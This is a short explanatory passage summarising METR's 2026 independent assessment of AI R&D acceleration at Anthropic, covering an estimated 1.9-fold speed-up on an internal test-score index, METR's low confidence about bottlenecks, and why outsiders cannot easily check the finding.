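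In 2026 METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that since October 2025, Anthropic's models had been improving at an estimated 1.9 times the earlier rate on the company's own index of test scores (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR saw no sign of a major bottleneck in algorithms, computing or data that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. But it said it was not confident in this conclusion, and its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

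Outsiders can't easily check that judgment. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors, and much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The index also mainly covers tasks that are easy to check, so an obstacle in judgment or physical work could already exist without slowing the index's growth.
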